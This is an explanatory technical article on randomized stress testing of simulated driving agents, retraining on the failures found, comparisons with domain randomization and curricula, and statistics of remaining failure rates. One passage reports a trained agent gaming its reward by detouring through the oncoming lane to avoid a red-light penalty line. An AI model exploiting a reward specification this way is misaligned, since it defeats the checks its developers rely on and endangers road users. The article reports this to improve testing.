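# Randomized stress testing of driving agents in simulation, with retraining on the failures it finds

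## The procedure, step by step

Randomized stress testing is a method for finding faults in self-driving software. Engineers run the driving agent, the trained program under test, through large numbers of randomly generated situations in a simulator and record the ones in which it crashes, leaves the road or gets stuck. The agent turns what it observes into steering, throttle and braking. Its rule for doing so, called its policy, comes from training rather than a programmer's instructions, so nobody can check it by reading the code. After a round of testing, engineers can retrain the agent on the recorded failures and test it again. This loop is easy to automate, but it is much harder to determine how much of the space of possible failures it finds and removes, or even how to measure this.

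The search for failures is older than the retraining. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, trace it to 1992, when Schultz and colleagues used genetic algorithms to expose weaknesses in the controllers of autonomous aircraft. These algorithms breed new test cases from the most damaging earlier ones. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, combined search and retraining for a program that only detects cars in road images. They generated images, added those the detector got wrong to its training set, retrained it and repeated the process. The toolkit *VERIFAI* (2019) combined both steps in one piece of software. Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022), in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, ran the whole loop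 on an agent that controls a car's speed. Their set-up is simple enough to serve as the running example.

### One car behind another

Two cars drive in a single lane on a straight highway. The agent controls the follower, and a fixed formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controls the leader. Ten times a second, the agent observes five numbers (its speed, its acceleration, how fast that acceleration is changing, the gap between the cars, and their difference in speed) and outputs one number that sets the throttle or the brake. The simulator computes both cars' movements for at most 25 seconds.

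A scenario is one fully specified situation of this kind, and here four numbers are enough to specify it:

$$x = (v_F,\; v_L,\; d,\; v_L^{\text{end}})$$

Each scenario specifies the follower's initial speed, the leader's initial speed, the initial gap between the two cars, and the leader's target speed. In the scenario (30, 30, 40, 10), both cars start at 30 metres per second, about 108 km/h, with 40 metres between them, and the leader slows to 10 metres per second.

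Once a scenario is a vector, a computer can generate any number of new ones, and an engineer can estimate from traffic recordings how probable each one is. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) give both reasons for using vectors in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, and they also measure the effect of the simplification. They took episodes in which a leading vehicle braked from recordings of German motorways and reduced each to the vehicle's initial speed, final speed and mean deceleration, much as United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, does. Many failures that their simulated drivers had shown with the recorded braking disappeared with the simplified version, and drawing more random scenarios cannot test the details that the vector leaves out.

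### The loop

1. Freeze the agent, so that it learns nothing while under test.
2. Draw a scenario at random from the scenario distribution, the rule that fixes how likely each combination of values is.
3. Run the scenario in the simulator.
4. Check the run against the failure criterion.
5. If the agent failed, store the scenario's four numbers and a recording of the run.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the stopping rule applies.
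7. Retrain the agent on the stored failures, usually mixed with ordinary scenarios, because training on failures alone can cost the agent abilities it had before.
8. Freeze the new agent and test it on freshly drawn scenarios. If it still fails too often, return to step 2.

An agent's failure rate is the probability that it fails in a scenario drawn from a stated distribution. Engineers freeze the agent during testing because, if it kept learning between tests, each run would test a slightly different agent. Freezing also distinguishes this procedure from domain randomization, in which engineers randomly vary the simulator's settings during training.

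### Choosing the scenarios

The simplest distribution is uniform, where every value within a range is equally likely. Dagdanov and colleagues vary the follower's speed from 10 to 40 metres per second and the gap from 10 to 120 metres. Uniform sampling produces rare combinations as readily as common ones, which helps in finding faults, but the resulting failure rate is a poor estimate of how often the agent would fail on a real road. Estimating that requires sampling from the operational distribution, which matches real driving, and most of those tests will be uneventful. Dreossi and colleagues add that purely random points tend to cluster and leave gaps, and they also use number sequences designed to fill the space more evenly. Another option is guided search, which uses earlier results to choose each new test in order to find failures sooner.

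Wide ranges also include scenarios in which no driver could avoid a crash. Suppose the follower starts at 40 metres per second, 10 metres behind a leader that holds a steady 10 metres per second. If the follower can slow by at most 4 metres per second each second, it needs 7.5 seconds to match the leader's speed, and would close 112.5 metres in that time. The crash is unavoidable and shows no fault in the agent. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) screens out such cases before retraining, along with scenarios that are physically impossible or in which the other traffic breaks the rules of the road. A simpler check is to run another driver in the same scenarios. Dagdanov and colleagues ran the Intelligent Driver Model as the follower in 1,000 risky scenarios, and it crashed in none of them, so their trained agents' crashes there were avoidable.

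### Choosing the criterion

A collision is the obvious criterion, but collisions are rare in a competent agent, and a near miss may reveal the same fault. Many testers therefore use time to collision, the time until two cars would touch if both kept their present speeds:

$$\text{TTC}(t) = \frac{d(t)}{v_F(t) - v_L(t)} \quad \text{when } v_F(t) > v_L(t)$$

In the example scenario, the leader and follower start at the same speed, so the measure is undefined. A few seconds later, the leader may have slowed to 20 metres per second and the follower to 28, with 28 metres between them. Dividing the gap by the difference in speed gives 28 / 8 = 3.5 seconds. The tester takes the lowest value in the whole run and counts the run as a failure if that value is below a threshold.

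The formula does not supply the threshold. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) lists 1.25, 1.5 and 4 seconds from earlier research. *SEIDM* (2026), on a car-following model, uses 2.7 seconds, from a Chinese standard for commercial vehicles. A count of failures means little without the rule that produced it, because different rules can give very different counts. De Gelder and Op den Camp tested several models of a human driver in 4,820 simulations in which the car ahead braked. The model of a "careful and competent" driver from Regulation 157 collided in 1,303 of them, but its time to collision dropped below one second in 3,221. It failed 2,482 times on a third criterion, which measures how close the braking needed came to the car's limit. A model built to keep a safe distance at all times failed 6, 26 and 20 times on the same three criteria.

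Time to collision is also undefined when the follower is no faster than the leader, even if the follower is 5 metres behind at motorway speed. Laughter found it undefined in 51% of some 745,000 moments of car-following on a Chinese expressway. *SEIDM* therefore adds time headway, the gap divided by the follower's own speed, which is short whenever the follower is tailgating. For agents that also steer, the criterion has to cover more than the car in front. In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) count collisions that are the agent's fault and departures from the drivable area.

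### When to stop and when to retrain

A tester can stop after a fixed number of runs, after a fixed number of failures, or when the draws have covered the space densely enough. Dagdanov and colleagues stop each round after 8,192 runs. Dreossi and colleagues stop once they have collected enough failures or covered enough of the space, and they end the whole loop when the retrained program reaches a desired accuracy. Stopping because nothing has gone wrong for a while is risky. Kuutti and colleagues describe two neural networks for car-following that had each completed ten simulated hours of tests with randomized lead-car manoeuvres and no collisions. A lead car trained to provoke crashes later made both collide.

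The driving systems described here retrain after a batch of tests rather than after every failure. Retraining after every failure would avoid spending test runs on finding the same fault twice, but a single crash may be a fluke, and it shows only one point of what may be a large failure region (a set of scenarios in which the agent fails for the same reason). Each retraining also takes computing time and can disrupt other behaviour the agent has learned. Dagdanov and colleagues train their agent for 300,000 further steps after each batch. They store every tested scenario, including the harmless ones, which makes sense only because most of their search methods steer towards dangerous cases. If they tested a competent agent on scenarios drawn purely at random, the store would consist almost entirely of uneventful drives.

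### Ways to retrain

A stored failure shows where the agent went wrong but not what it should have done. One way for the agent to learn this is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to increase that reward. The engineer starts training runs in the failed scenario. In the car-following case, the agent earns points for speed and for staying between 0.8 and 2 seconds behind the leader, and loses points for jerky driving. A crash deducts ten points and ends the run, so the agent can earn no more points in it. Half of the training runs start from uniform random draws and half from the stored tests, with newer batches weighted more heavily. With three batches in store, the newest supplies a quarter of all runs and the oldest a twelfth.

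The alternative is imitation learning, in which the agent learns to reproduce a corrected run supplied by a person or program. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, have a rule-based expert drive scenarios in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and train the agent on the expert's path. Sun and colleagues worry that imitating a wholly different path would overwrite the agent's good behavior along with the bad. They search a bank of human trajectories for those that are safe in the same scene and choose the one closest to the failed attempt. The agent imitates that trajectory and then goes on to reinforcement learning.

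Correcting the agent's last action before a crash usually doesn't help, because the mistake happened several seconds earlier. If the follower hits the leader at second 12, it probably should have braked at second 9. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, therefore search the four seconds before a failure for moments when a safe path still existed. They train on those paths and discard the moments when none of the available paths was safe.

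In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the agent's running estimate of how well the drive is going to choose where to restart. They return to the last stored state at which that estimate was still reasonably high and let the same frozen policy try again in other driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. If a retry succeeds without causing new harm to another vehicle, they repeat it with fresh random numbers to rule out luck. The agent learns to imitate the retry only if it succeeds again, and its ordinary training continues alongside.

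With either kind of training, if the stored scenario never changes, an agent that practises (30, 30, 40, 10) often enough may learn to brake hard in exactly that situation and still crash at a gap of 36 metres. The usual precaution is to vary the failure, for instance by shifting each speed by a metre or two per second and the gap by a few metres. Luo and colleagues do this on a larger scale. They sort their pedestrian scenarios into four groups by the time to collision when the pedestrian first becomes visible, measure each group's failure rate, and generate new scenarios in proportion to it, so a group with twice the failure rate receives twice as many. Do and colleagues have a language model write new scenarios from a diagnosis of what went wrong.

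Engineers can also draw a larger training set from the whole scenario distribution instead of targeting individual failures. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) compares the options for a program that keeps an aircraft on the runway. A new general training set did not eliminate every failure, so the engineers tried a set that over-represented the failure cases. Adding the failures to the old training data did no better than generating a larger set from scratch.

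### Judging the repair

After retraining, rerunning the stored failures is a useful check that the training had some effect, but a pass does not prove that the problem is fixed. The agent may have memorized those scenarios. It may also pass by chance if its actions or the traffic are partly random. For example, if an agent crashes in a scenario one time in five, a single crash is enough to store that scenario, yet the same agent would pass a rerun four times out of five without any retraining.

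Evidence that retraining helped has to come from scenarios held out of the retraining. A random generator makes these easy to produce, so the tester can draw a new batch, run the old and new agents on it, and compare their failure rates. Scenarios can lose their value as evidence even if the agent never trains on them. Luo and colleagues split their 140 reconstructed street scenes into 100 for training, 20 for development and 20 for a sealed test. They don't train the agent on the development scenes, but they use the results from them to choose which version of the agent to keep and which scenarios to generate next, so over five rounds the agent comes to suit those scenes. They don't use the sealed scenes for any decision until the end.

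Studies differ in how strictly they separate training scenarios from test scenarios. Sun and colleagues look for failures only in the training portion of their benchmark and keep the test portion for evaluation. Gong and colleagues collect mistakes, retrain and report scores on the same benchmark scenarios, so their gains show that an agent can correct known failures but not how it would handle new scenarios. Do and colleagues build their test set by pooling the critical scenarios from all the generators they compare, including their own, which favours an agent trained on their generator's style of scenario. Even results on newly sampled scenarios that were not used in training apply only to the distribution those scenarios came from, so passing 10,000 new car-following scenarios is not evidence that an agent can handle pedestrians.

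## How it differs from randomizing scenarios during training

Domain randomization uses the same kind of random generator as the test-and-retrain loop, but the agent learns from every run, without a separate step to collect failures. The method comes from robotics, where programs trained in a single simulator often failed on real machines because the lighting, friction and motors were slightly different. An agent trained in many versions of the simulator should cope better with reality. Almási, Moni and Gyires-Tóth (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World*, trained a lane-following agent this way for a small wheeled robot, which then completed 48 of 50 drives on a physical model-town track. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found that their agents made no meaningful progress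 in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, unless each simulated car's steering and acceleration were randomly scaled by up to 10% during training.

### The objectives

Let $\pi$ be a policy, $x$ a scenario and $p$ the scenario distribution. The return $R(\pi, x)$ is the total reward an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect to collect in scenario $x$. Domain randomization seeks the policy with the highest average return:

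$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[R(\pi, x)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}$ is the average over scenarios drawn from $p$, which in the basic method stays fixed throughout training.

The test-and-retrain loop alternates between measuring and training. In round $k$, engineers freeze the policy $\pi_k$, estimate its failure rate $F(\pi_k)$, and then train its successor $\pi_{k+1}$:

$$F(\pi_k) = \Pr_{x \sim p}[\pi_k \text{ fails in } x]$$

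$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_k}\,[R(\pi, x)], \qquad q_k = (1-w)\,p + w f_k$$

$\Pr$ is a probability, and $\arg\max$ picks the policy with the highest value. The distribution $f_k$ covers the failures found so far, for instance by giving each one an equal chance, and $w$ is the share of training runs drawn from it. Dagdanov and colleagues' half-and-half split corresponds to $w = 0.5$, although their store also held harmless scenarios. If $w = 0$, the training step is ordinary domain randomization.

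Worst-case training ignores probabilities altogether:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{x \in X} R(\pi, x)$$

$X$ is the set of allowed scenarios, and $\min$ picks the one in which the policy does worst. In practice, a second program, the adversary, learns to choose scenarios that lower the agent's return, while the agent learns to raise it.

This objective depends heavily on what $X$ contains. If it includes an unavoidable crash, every policy has about the same worst case, and the objective barely distinguishes a good driver from a bad one. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* with a robot looking for a bowl in one of three cabinets. One cabinet is locked, and the robot loses reward for a failed attempt. The adversary favours putting the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns not to try.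 They penalize the adversary for choosing any scenario in which no policy could reach a set return. In a grid world and three simulated control tasks, agents trained this way did better in the hardest solvable cases than agents trained with plain worst-case training or domain randomization.

### How often the agent practises a rare scenario

Suppose an agent always fails in one kind of scenario, which makes up one in a thousand draws from $p$. Training consists of a million runs, and the loop also runs 10,000 tests beforehand. Those tests will contain the scenario about ten times. If the tests reveal no other failures and $w = 0.5$, half the training runs start from this scenario, and the other half include it about 500 more times by chance. A scenario that makes up one in a million draws has only a 1% chance of appearing in the tests.

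| Runs that practise the scenario, out of a million | One draw in 1,000 | One draw in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 1,000 | 1 |
| Loop, if the tests found it | 500,500 | about 500,000 |
| Loop, if the tests missed it | 500 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case training | up to 1,000,000 | up to 1,000,000 |

In the first case, the loop gives the agent about 500 times as much practice on a known failure. It also halves the practice on everything the tests missed, which matters if the tests found only a small share of the failures that exist. The half million targeted runs come from ten recorded crashes, so each crash is repeated 50,000 times unless the engineers vary it. The worst-case figures apply as long as the scenario remains the hardest one the adversary can find.

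An agent that rarely practises a scenario can still learn to handle it. If the agent can recognize the scenario and handle it without driving worse elsewhere, the policy with the highest average return will do so. But training seldom reaches that ideal policy, and rare failures have little effect on the average it optimizes. If a crash loses ten points and the scenario occurs once in a thousand drives, crashing every time lowers the average return by only 0.01. A habit that gains 0.02 points on every ordinary drive, such as following a little more closely, would raise the average even if it caused those crashes. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in a very large training run. As the agents improved, the data came to consist mostly of orderly driving in a straight line, which offered almost nothing more to learn.

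### Measuring failures, and missing them

The crashes logged during domain-randomized training don't give a failure rate for the finished agent, because the agent was still changing and often taking random actions in order to learn. Logs from the loop's retraining step don't either, because about half of those runs start from known failures. Worst-case training gives the agent's return in the hardest scenario the adversary found. That return is not a failure rate, and it is the true minimum only if the adversary searched well.

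The loop's test of a frozen agent gives a failure rate, and anyone who uses domain randomization can add such a test after training. Ten failures in 10,000 draws give an estimate of 0.1% for that agent, distribution and simulator. The rate may differ on a real robot. The agent that Almási and colleagues trained completed 48 of 50 drives on a real robot, but only 38 of 50 on a simulated version of the same track.

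If $p$ leaves out a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, domain randomization gives the agent no practice with it and the loop never tests for it. Worst-case training has the same gap if $X$ leaves out the hazard. With the loop, however, engineers can add failures from elsewhere to $f_k$, such as a crash recorded on a real road, without deciding how common they are.

The simulator can also be slightly wrong about hazards that it does include. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which an agent must keep its expected cost (here, a measure of harm) under a limit, and every simulator in the training set differs from reality by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. One action earns more reward than the safe alternative and stays within the limit in all the simulators. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 0.55, but the action's real cost is 0.60. *SPiDR* proves that domain randomization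 won't lead to the safe alternative, however those simulators are weighted. A frozen agent that takes the unsafe action would also pass a test in the same simulators.

### Methods in between

Several methods train the agent continuously, as domain randomization does, but use its results to choose what it practises. For example, automatic domain randomization, which OpenAI researchers used to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, starts training in a single fixed environment and widens the ranges of the random settings as the agent succeeds.

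*DR2L* (Niu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) adapts this to a five-lane motorway with eight other cars, whose starting speeds are random within limits. In about half the draws, the program sets one speed to the edge of its current range and records the agent's reward. After ten results at an edge, it widens the range if their average is high and narrows it if the average is low. The scenarios therefore get harder until the agent can barely handle them. This resembles the loop's test step, except that the agent keeps changing while the results come in. The test is also coarse, because the other speeds are random in each of the ten draws, and the average can be high even if one combination of speeds is fatal.

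Niu and colleagues compared their agent with others trained on fixed easy, medium and hard ranges. Their agent had no collisions in any of the three settings and averaged about 20 metres per second. The agent trained with plain domain randomization, using the hard ranges from the start, also had no collisions and averaged about 19. The experiment therefore shows a gain in speed over plain domain randomization, but no gain in safety. Niu and colleagues report only whether collisions occurred and don't give the number of trials, so the agents' failure rates could still differ considerably.

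Other methods choose scenarios that the agent is ready to learn from, an approach called curriculum learning. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, work with some 100,000 recorded traffic scenes and several scoring rules, one of which is called learnability:

$$U = s(1 - s)$$

Here $s$ is the success rate, the fraction of the agent's vehicles that reach their goals in that scene. The score peaks at 0.25 when half of them succeed. It falls to about 0.001 when 99.9% succeed and to zero when all of them fail. Domain randomization amounts to giving every scene the same score. The test-and-retrain loop would store a scene that the agent always fails, but this rule gives that scene no priority until the agent starts to succeed there. The program stores high-scoring scenes and replays them often. It also revisits scenes it has not used recently,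 because their scores date from an earlier version of the agent.

Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, score scenarios by how much better the drive went than the agent's own running estimate. An editing program then alters the highest-scoring scenarios, for example by adding a vehicle or changing its speed. A curriculum can also move away from failures for a while. In *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving* (2024), the program shifted training towards driving straight through intersections with few other vehicles.

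*F4R* is closer to the loop, since it starts from failures and randomizes around them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *F4R*, work with a robot arm that picks fruit, stacks bowls and puts blocks in drawers. When the arm fails, a language model that can interpret video identifies the conditions that seem responsible, and the system rebuilds the scene in a simulator. It then draws new scenes from

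$$f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded failures and $f_i$ is a distribution centred on failure $i$. Within each $f_i$, only the conditions that the diagnosis blames will vary. For the car-following scenario (30, 30, 40, 10), a diagnosis that blamed the gap would lead to new scenarios with gaps of perhaps 35 to 45 metres and unchanged speeds. A wrong diagnosis would vary the wrong thing. In a check on 80 recorded attempts, the model's first diagnosis matched the human one in 69.

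### Head-to-head comparisons

The *F4R* experiments compared targeted and broad randomization by training two versions of the arm's policy with the same architecture, training settings and number of simulated attempts. Only the distribution of practice scenes differed. Yu and colleagues then tested each version on the real arm in four tasks, with 20 attempts per task under ordinary conditions and 20 under the conditions that had caused failures. Under the failure conditions, the targeted version succeeded in 72 of 80 attempts (90%) and the broadly randomized version in 62 (77.5%). Under ordinary conditions, they succeeded in 75 and 70 of 80 attempts, respectively.

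With so few trials, the 12.5-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 24 points. The targeted version had also practised the failure conditions, so its advantage there is expected. More interestingly, the targeting did no visible harm under ordinary conditions, perhaps because Yu and colleagues kept the original demonstrations in the training data. Broad randomization also did well. Before either kind of training, the policy had succeeded in only 26% of attempts under the failure conditions, so the broad version achieved about four-fifths of the targeted version's improvement.

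*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap for a mobile robot with an arm. A learned model predicts the effects of the robot's actions, for instance that the capsules in a cup will move when the cup does. After a failure, a search program generates simulated scenes that resemble the failure and actions for which the model's predictions are uncertain. A model retrained on this data completed 86% of simulated table-tidying tasks, against 48% for a version the researchers call domain randomization. Each figure averages 300 trials, 100 each with three, five and seven objects, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

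But the 48% came from a version that also generated its data around the failure, randomizing the objects and surroundings while keeping the actions fixed, so it does not measure the effect of broad randomization. Huang and colleagues do not state how much data that version received, so the comparison may not have used equal amounts of data. In a more relevant comparison, adding 2,000 untargeted examples to the 40,000 in the original training set raised success from 11% to 16%, while 20 targeted examples raised it to 86%. However, the 2,000 examples made up less than 5% of a large training set, whereas the 20 had a separate round of training, with 200 passes through the data. Huang and colleagues show that a few well-chosen examples can repair a specific gap in a model's knowledge, but the size of the advantage is partly due to this difference in training.

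Few driving studies compare domain randomization with a full test-and-retrain loop on an equal budget. Most of the direct evidence concerns curricula. Koprulu and colleagues reached a 99% success rate a billion simulation steps earlier than domain randomization did, with 77% less computing time. Domain randomization also reached that rate, however, and the result does not show whether the last 1% of failures differed. Abouelazm and colleagues report success rates 9% higher in light traffic and 21% higher in dense traffic than baselines that included domain randomization. *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving* gave each method the same 150,000 steps and tested them all on the same held-out scenarios, but used only 12. None of these experiments froze an agent, collected its failures and retrained on them. The aircraft-taxiing study did retrain on failures,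 but found no advantage over a larger general set.

### The case for broad randomization alone

If enough varied practice eliminates rare failures, there may be little need to search for each one. The best evidence for this is Gigaflow, a simulator and training system built at Apple. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used self-play, in which copies of one agent control all the traffic and learn from one another. They randomly stretched, sheared and flipped eight maps, and varied the vehicles' sizes and handling. They also varied the weights in the reward, so some drivers were cautious while others ran red lights or, occasionally, drove against the traffic. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on eight graphics processors. It cost under $8,000, based on the quoted price of less than $5 per million kilometres.

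The agent beat the best specialized systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. One of these, Waymax, replays recorded street scenes. The agent had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the researchers themselves attributed all but five to the simulated traffic or to scenes that began with vehicles already in collision. That is about one avoidable, at-fault collision in 8,800 scenarios, so a random test of 10,000 would be expected to find roughly one. In a long simulation with copies of itself, the agent drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The traffic in that simulation was unusually favourable, because the researchers had set every driver to put safety first and had reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' movements.

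Skills also appeared late in training without anyone targeting them. In a test where several lanes had to merge around an obstruction, cars in the far lane sometimes still got stuck after 10 billion steps, but all of them got through reliably after 100 billion. An engineer who stopped at 10 billion would have recorded a failure and perhaps built a repair for it, though more of the same training was enough. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), training at a larger scale on recorded scenes likewise brought crash rates well below those of earlier work.

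Gigaflow, however, does more than domain randomization. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discard up to 80% of the moments in each batch of experience, keeping those in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. The scenario distribution also changes during training because the other drivers improve along with the agent, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum. The distance driven may matter less than it seems. With a thousandth of the data and a similar amount of computing, *CaRL* (2025) scored 93.1 on one of the benchmarks, against Gigaflow's 93.8.

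A broadly trained agent still has failures, and more of the same training may not remove some of them. In self-play, an agent learns to drive among copies of itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) warns that such agents often adapt too closely to their own habits. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, note that these agents can settle on conventions that work well among themselves but are incompatible with human drivers. A test that uses the same copies as traffic would not reveal this. CounterPlay repairs failures that remain in agents trained by self-play.

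Sisask and colleagues followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and examined their agent's mistakes by hand. In 15% of 64 test scenarios with a pedestrian walking over a crosswalk, the agent drove across in front of them. It also mostly ignored stop signs unless another vehicle was coming. Their agent was much weaker than Gigaflow's. Its network was a tenth the size, and it had 57 years of simulated driving compared with 9,500, so longer training might fix some of these mistakes.

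Retraining with the same reward would not have fixed the agent's behaviour at red lights. The simulator marked each red light with a line across the incoming lane and penalized the agent for crossing it, so the agent learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane. The training reward did not penalize this, and a test-and-retrain loop that used the same line as its failure criterion would have recorded no failure. Sisask and colleagues noticed the problem only because CARLA checks for red-light violations by a different rule. They propose a further penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red.

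## What theory predicts about random tests, repairs and remaining failures

Probability theory relates the number of random tests to the failure rate that probably remains, both for an agent that passes every test and for one that engineers repair after each failure. Some of the assumptions behind these results fit ordinary software better than a neural network.

### Counting tests

Suppose engineers freeze an agent with failure rate $q$ and draw each scenario independently from the same distribution. The first failure comes on test $k$ if the agent passes $k-1$ tests and then fails, which has probability $(1-q)^{k-1}q$. The average number of tests up to and including the first failure is therefore

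$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,(1-q)^{k-1}q = \frac{1}{q}$$

An agent that fails in one scenario out of 1,000 takes 1,000 tests on average to fail for the first time, but the number varies widely. It has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row and a 5% chance of passing 3,000.

The calculation also works in reverse. If an agent has passed $n$ fresh tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be above zero, but a high rate would make such a clean record unlikely. Setting the probability of a clean record to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

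$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-q) \approx -q$ for small $q$. So 10,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, meaning that an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 10,000. This does not mean that this agent's rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.03%, because that probability also depends on how good such agents usually are.

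The standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when a driving system works as designed, applies the same calculation to distances. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. The accepted rate $A$ of unwarranted braking is derived from how often human drivers have rear-end collisions, and the car must drive a distance of $-\ln(0.05)/A$, or about $3/A$, without braking unnecessarily. If the accepted rate were one event in 10 million kilometres, that distance would be about 30 million kilometres.

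A tester who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs a distance of about $4.7/A$, and one who tolerates two needs about $6.3/A$. A tester who starts with the $3/A$ test cannot legitimately extend the distance after seeing a failure, because this gives an unsafe system extra chances to pass. Betschinske and colleagues explain that if engineers modify the system after a failure, they have to start a new test.

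This rule requires many tests in a test-and-retrain loop, because every retraining produces a different agent and the clean tests from earlier rounds no longer count. Repeating the rounds until one is clean also weakens the result. If an agent's failure rate is exactly at the limit and retraining never changes it, the agent has a 5% chance of passing each round and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten rounds. A tester who plans ten rounds can correct for this by allowing only a 0.5% chance per round, which raises the number of clean tests needed in a round from $3/q$ to $5.3/q$.

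### Failures with a common cause

The effect of a repair depends on how many separate causes the failures have, so the $3/n$ bound does not predict it. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) develops a model of this for ordinary software, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to self-driving cars.

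The model divides an agent's failures into failure regions that do not overlap. It assumes that each test is an independent draw from the operational distribution and that testers notice every failure. It also assumes that once a test hits a region, engineers repair the whole region without causing new failures.

Take an agent with a single failure region of probability $q$. All $t$ tests miss the region with probability $(1-q)^t$, in which case the failure rate is still $q$. Otherwise engineers repair it and the rate is zero. The expected rate after $t$ tests is therefore

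$$E = q(1-q)^t$$

For a failure region covering 1% of scenarios and 100 tests, this gives an average remaining failure rate of 0.37%. If engineers put many such agents through 100 tests, about 63% of the agents would have no failures left, and the other 37% would still fail in 1% of scenarios.

For an agent with $m$ regions, the expected rates add up:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i(1-q_i)^t$$

Suppose an agent has one large failure region with probability 0.01 and ten small ones with probability 0.0001 each. Its failure rate starts at 0.011.

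| Random tests | Expected failure rate left | Reduction | Regions found, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0047 | 58% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 92% | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 97% | 7.3 |
| 30,000 | 0.00005 | 99.5% | 10.5 |

After 1,000 tests, the failure rate has fallen by 92%, although engineers have found only about 2 of the 11 regions on average. Random tests tend to find the regions that matter most first, because the probability of hitting a region is also its contribution to the failure rate. Progress then slows, and the first 1,000 tests reduce the rate about 19 times as much as the next 9,000.

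These figures are the same whether engineers repair each region as soon as a test hits it or wait until the end of the batch, because they depend only on whether a test hit the region. The timing does affect which failures are recorded. In this example, an agent frozen until the end of the batch would fail about 11 times in 1,000 tests, and about ten of those failures would come from the large region. If retraining were then equally likely to pick each recorded failure, about ten-elevenths of the targeted practice would go to the large region, which might need less.

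The repaired agent may also look better than it is. With nine small failure regions left, it has a 41% chance of passing another 1,000 tests without a failure. The $3/n$ bound still holds in that case, because 1,000 tests without a failure only put the failure rate below 0.3%, and the true rate is 0.09%.

### Rare failures

The size of the failure regions can matter more than the failure rate, but in practice testers don't know it. Suppose two agents each fail in 1% of scenarios, the first because of one region that covers 1% of scenarios and the second because of 10,000 regions that each cover one in a million. In 1,000 tests, each agent fails about ten times. Repairing the failures found removes all of the first agent's failures but only about ten of the second agent's 10,000 regions, so the second agent's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.999%.

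The recorded failures show which case is more likely. The first agent fails ten times for the same reason, while the second fails for ten different reasons. The model turns this into an estimate. With a frozen agent, the expected number of regions that the tests hit exactly once is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} t\,q_i(1-q_i)^{t-1}$$

Dividing this by $t$ gives almost exactly the formula for the failure rate left after repair. A tester can therefore estimate the remaining rate by dividing the number of regions that appeared exactly once by the number of tests. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. It is zero for the first agent and 10/1,000, or 1%, for the second.

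The estimate is rough when the count is low. In the example with 11 regions, a tester would usually see zero, one or two regions exactly once, and would therefore estimate a remaining rate of 0%, 0.1% or 0.2%. The tester also has to sort the failures by cause, which involves guesswork with a neural network because a recording doesn't show which crashes a single retraining would remove.

Many faults in ordinary software seem to cause failures very rarely. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1980 study by E. Adams of large IBM systems, in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each would cause a failure on average only once in 5,000 years of operation. A test method that finds mostly such bugs can lead to many repairs but hardly change the risk. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would reduce the failure rate as much as removing 1,000 of these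 bugs.

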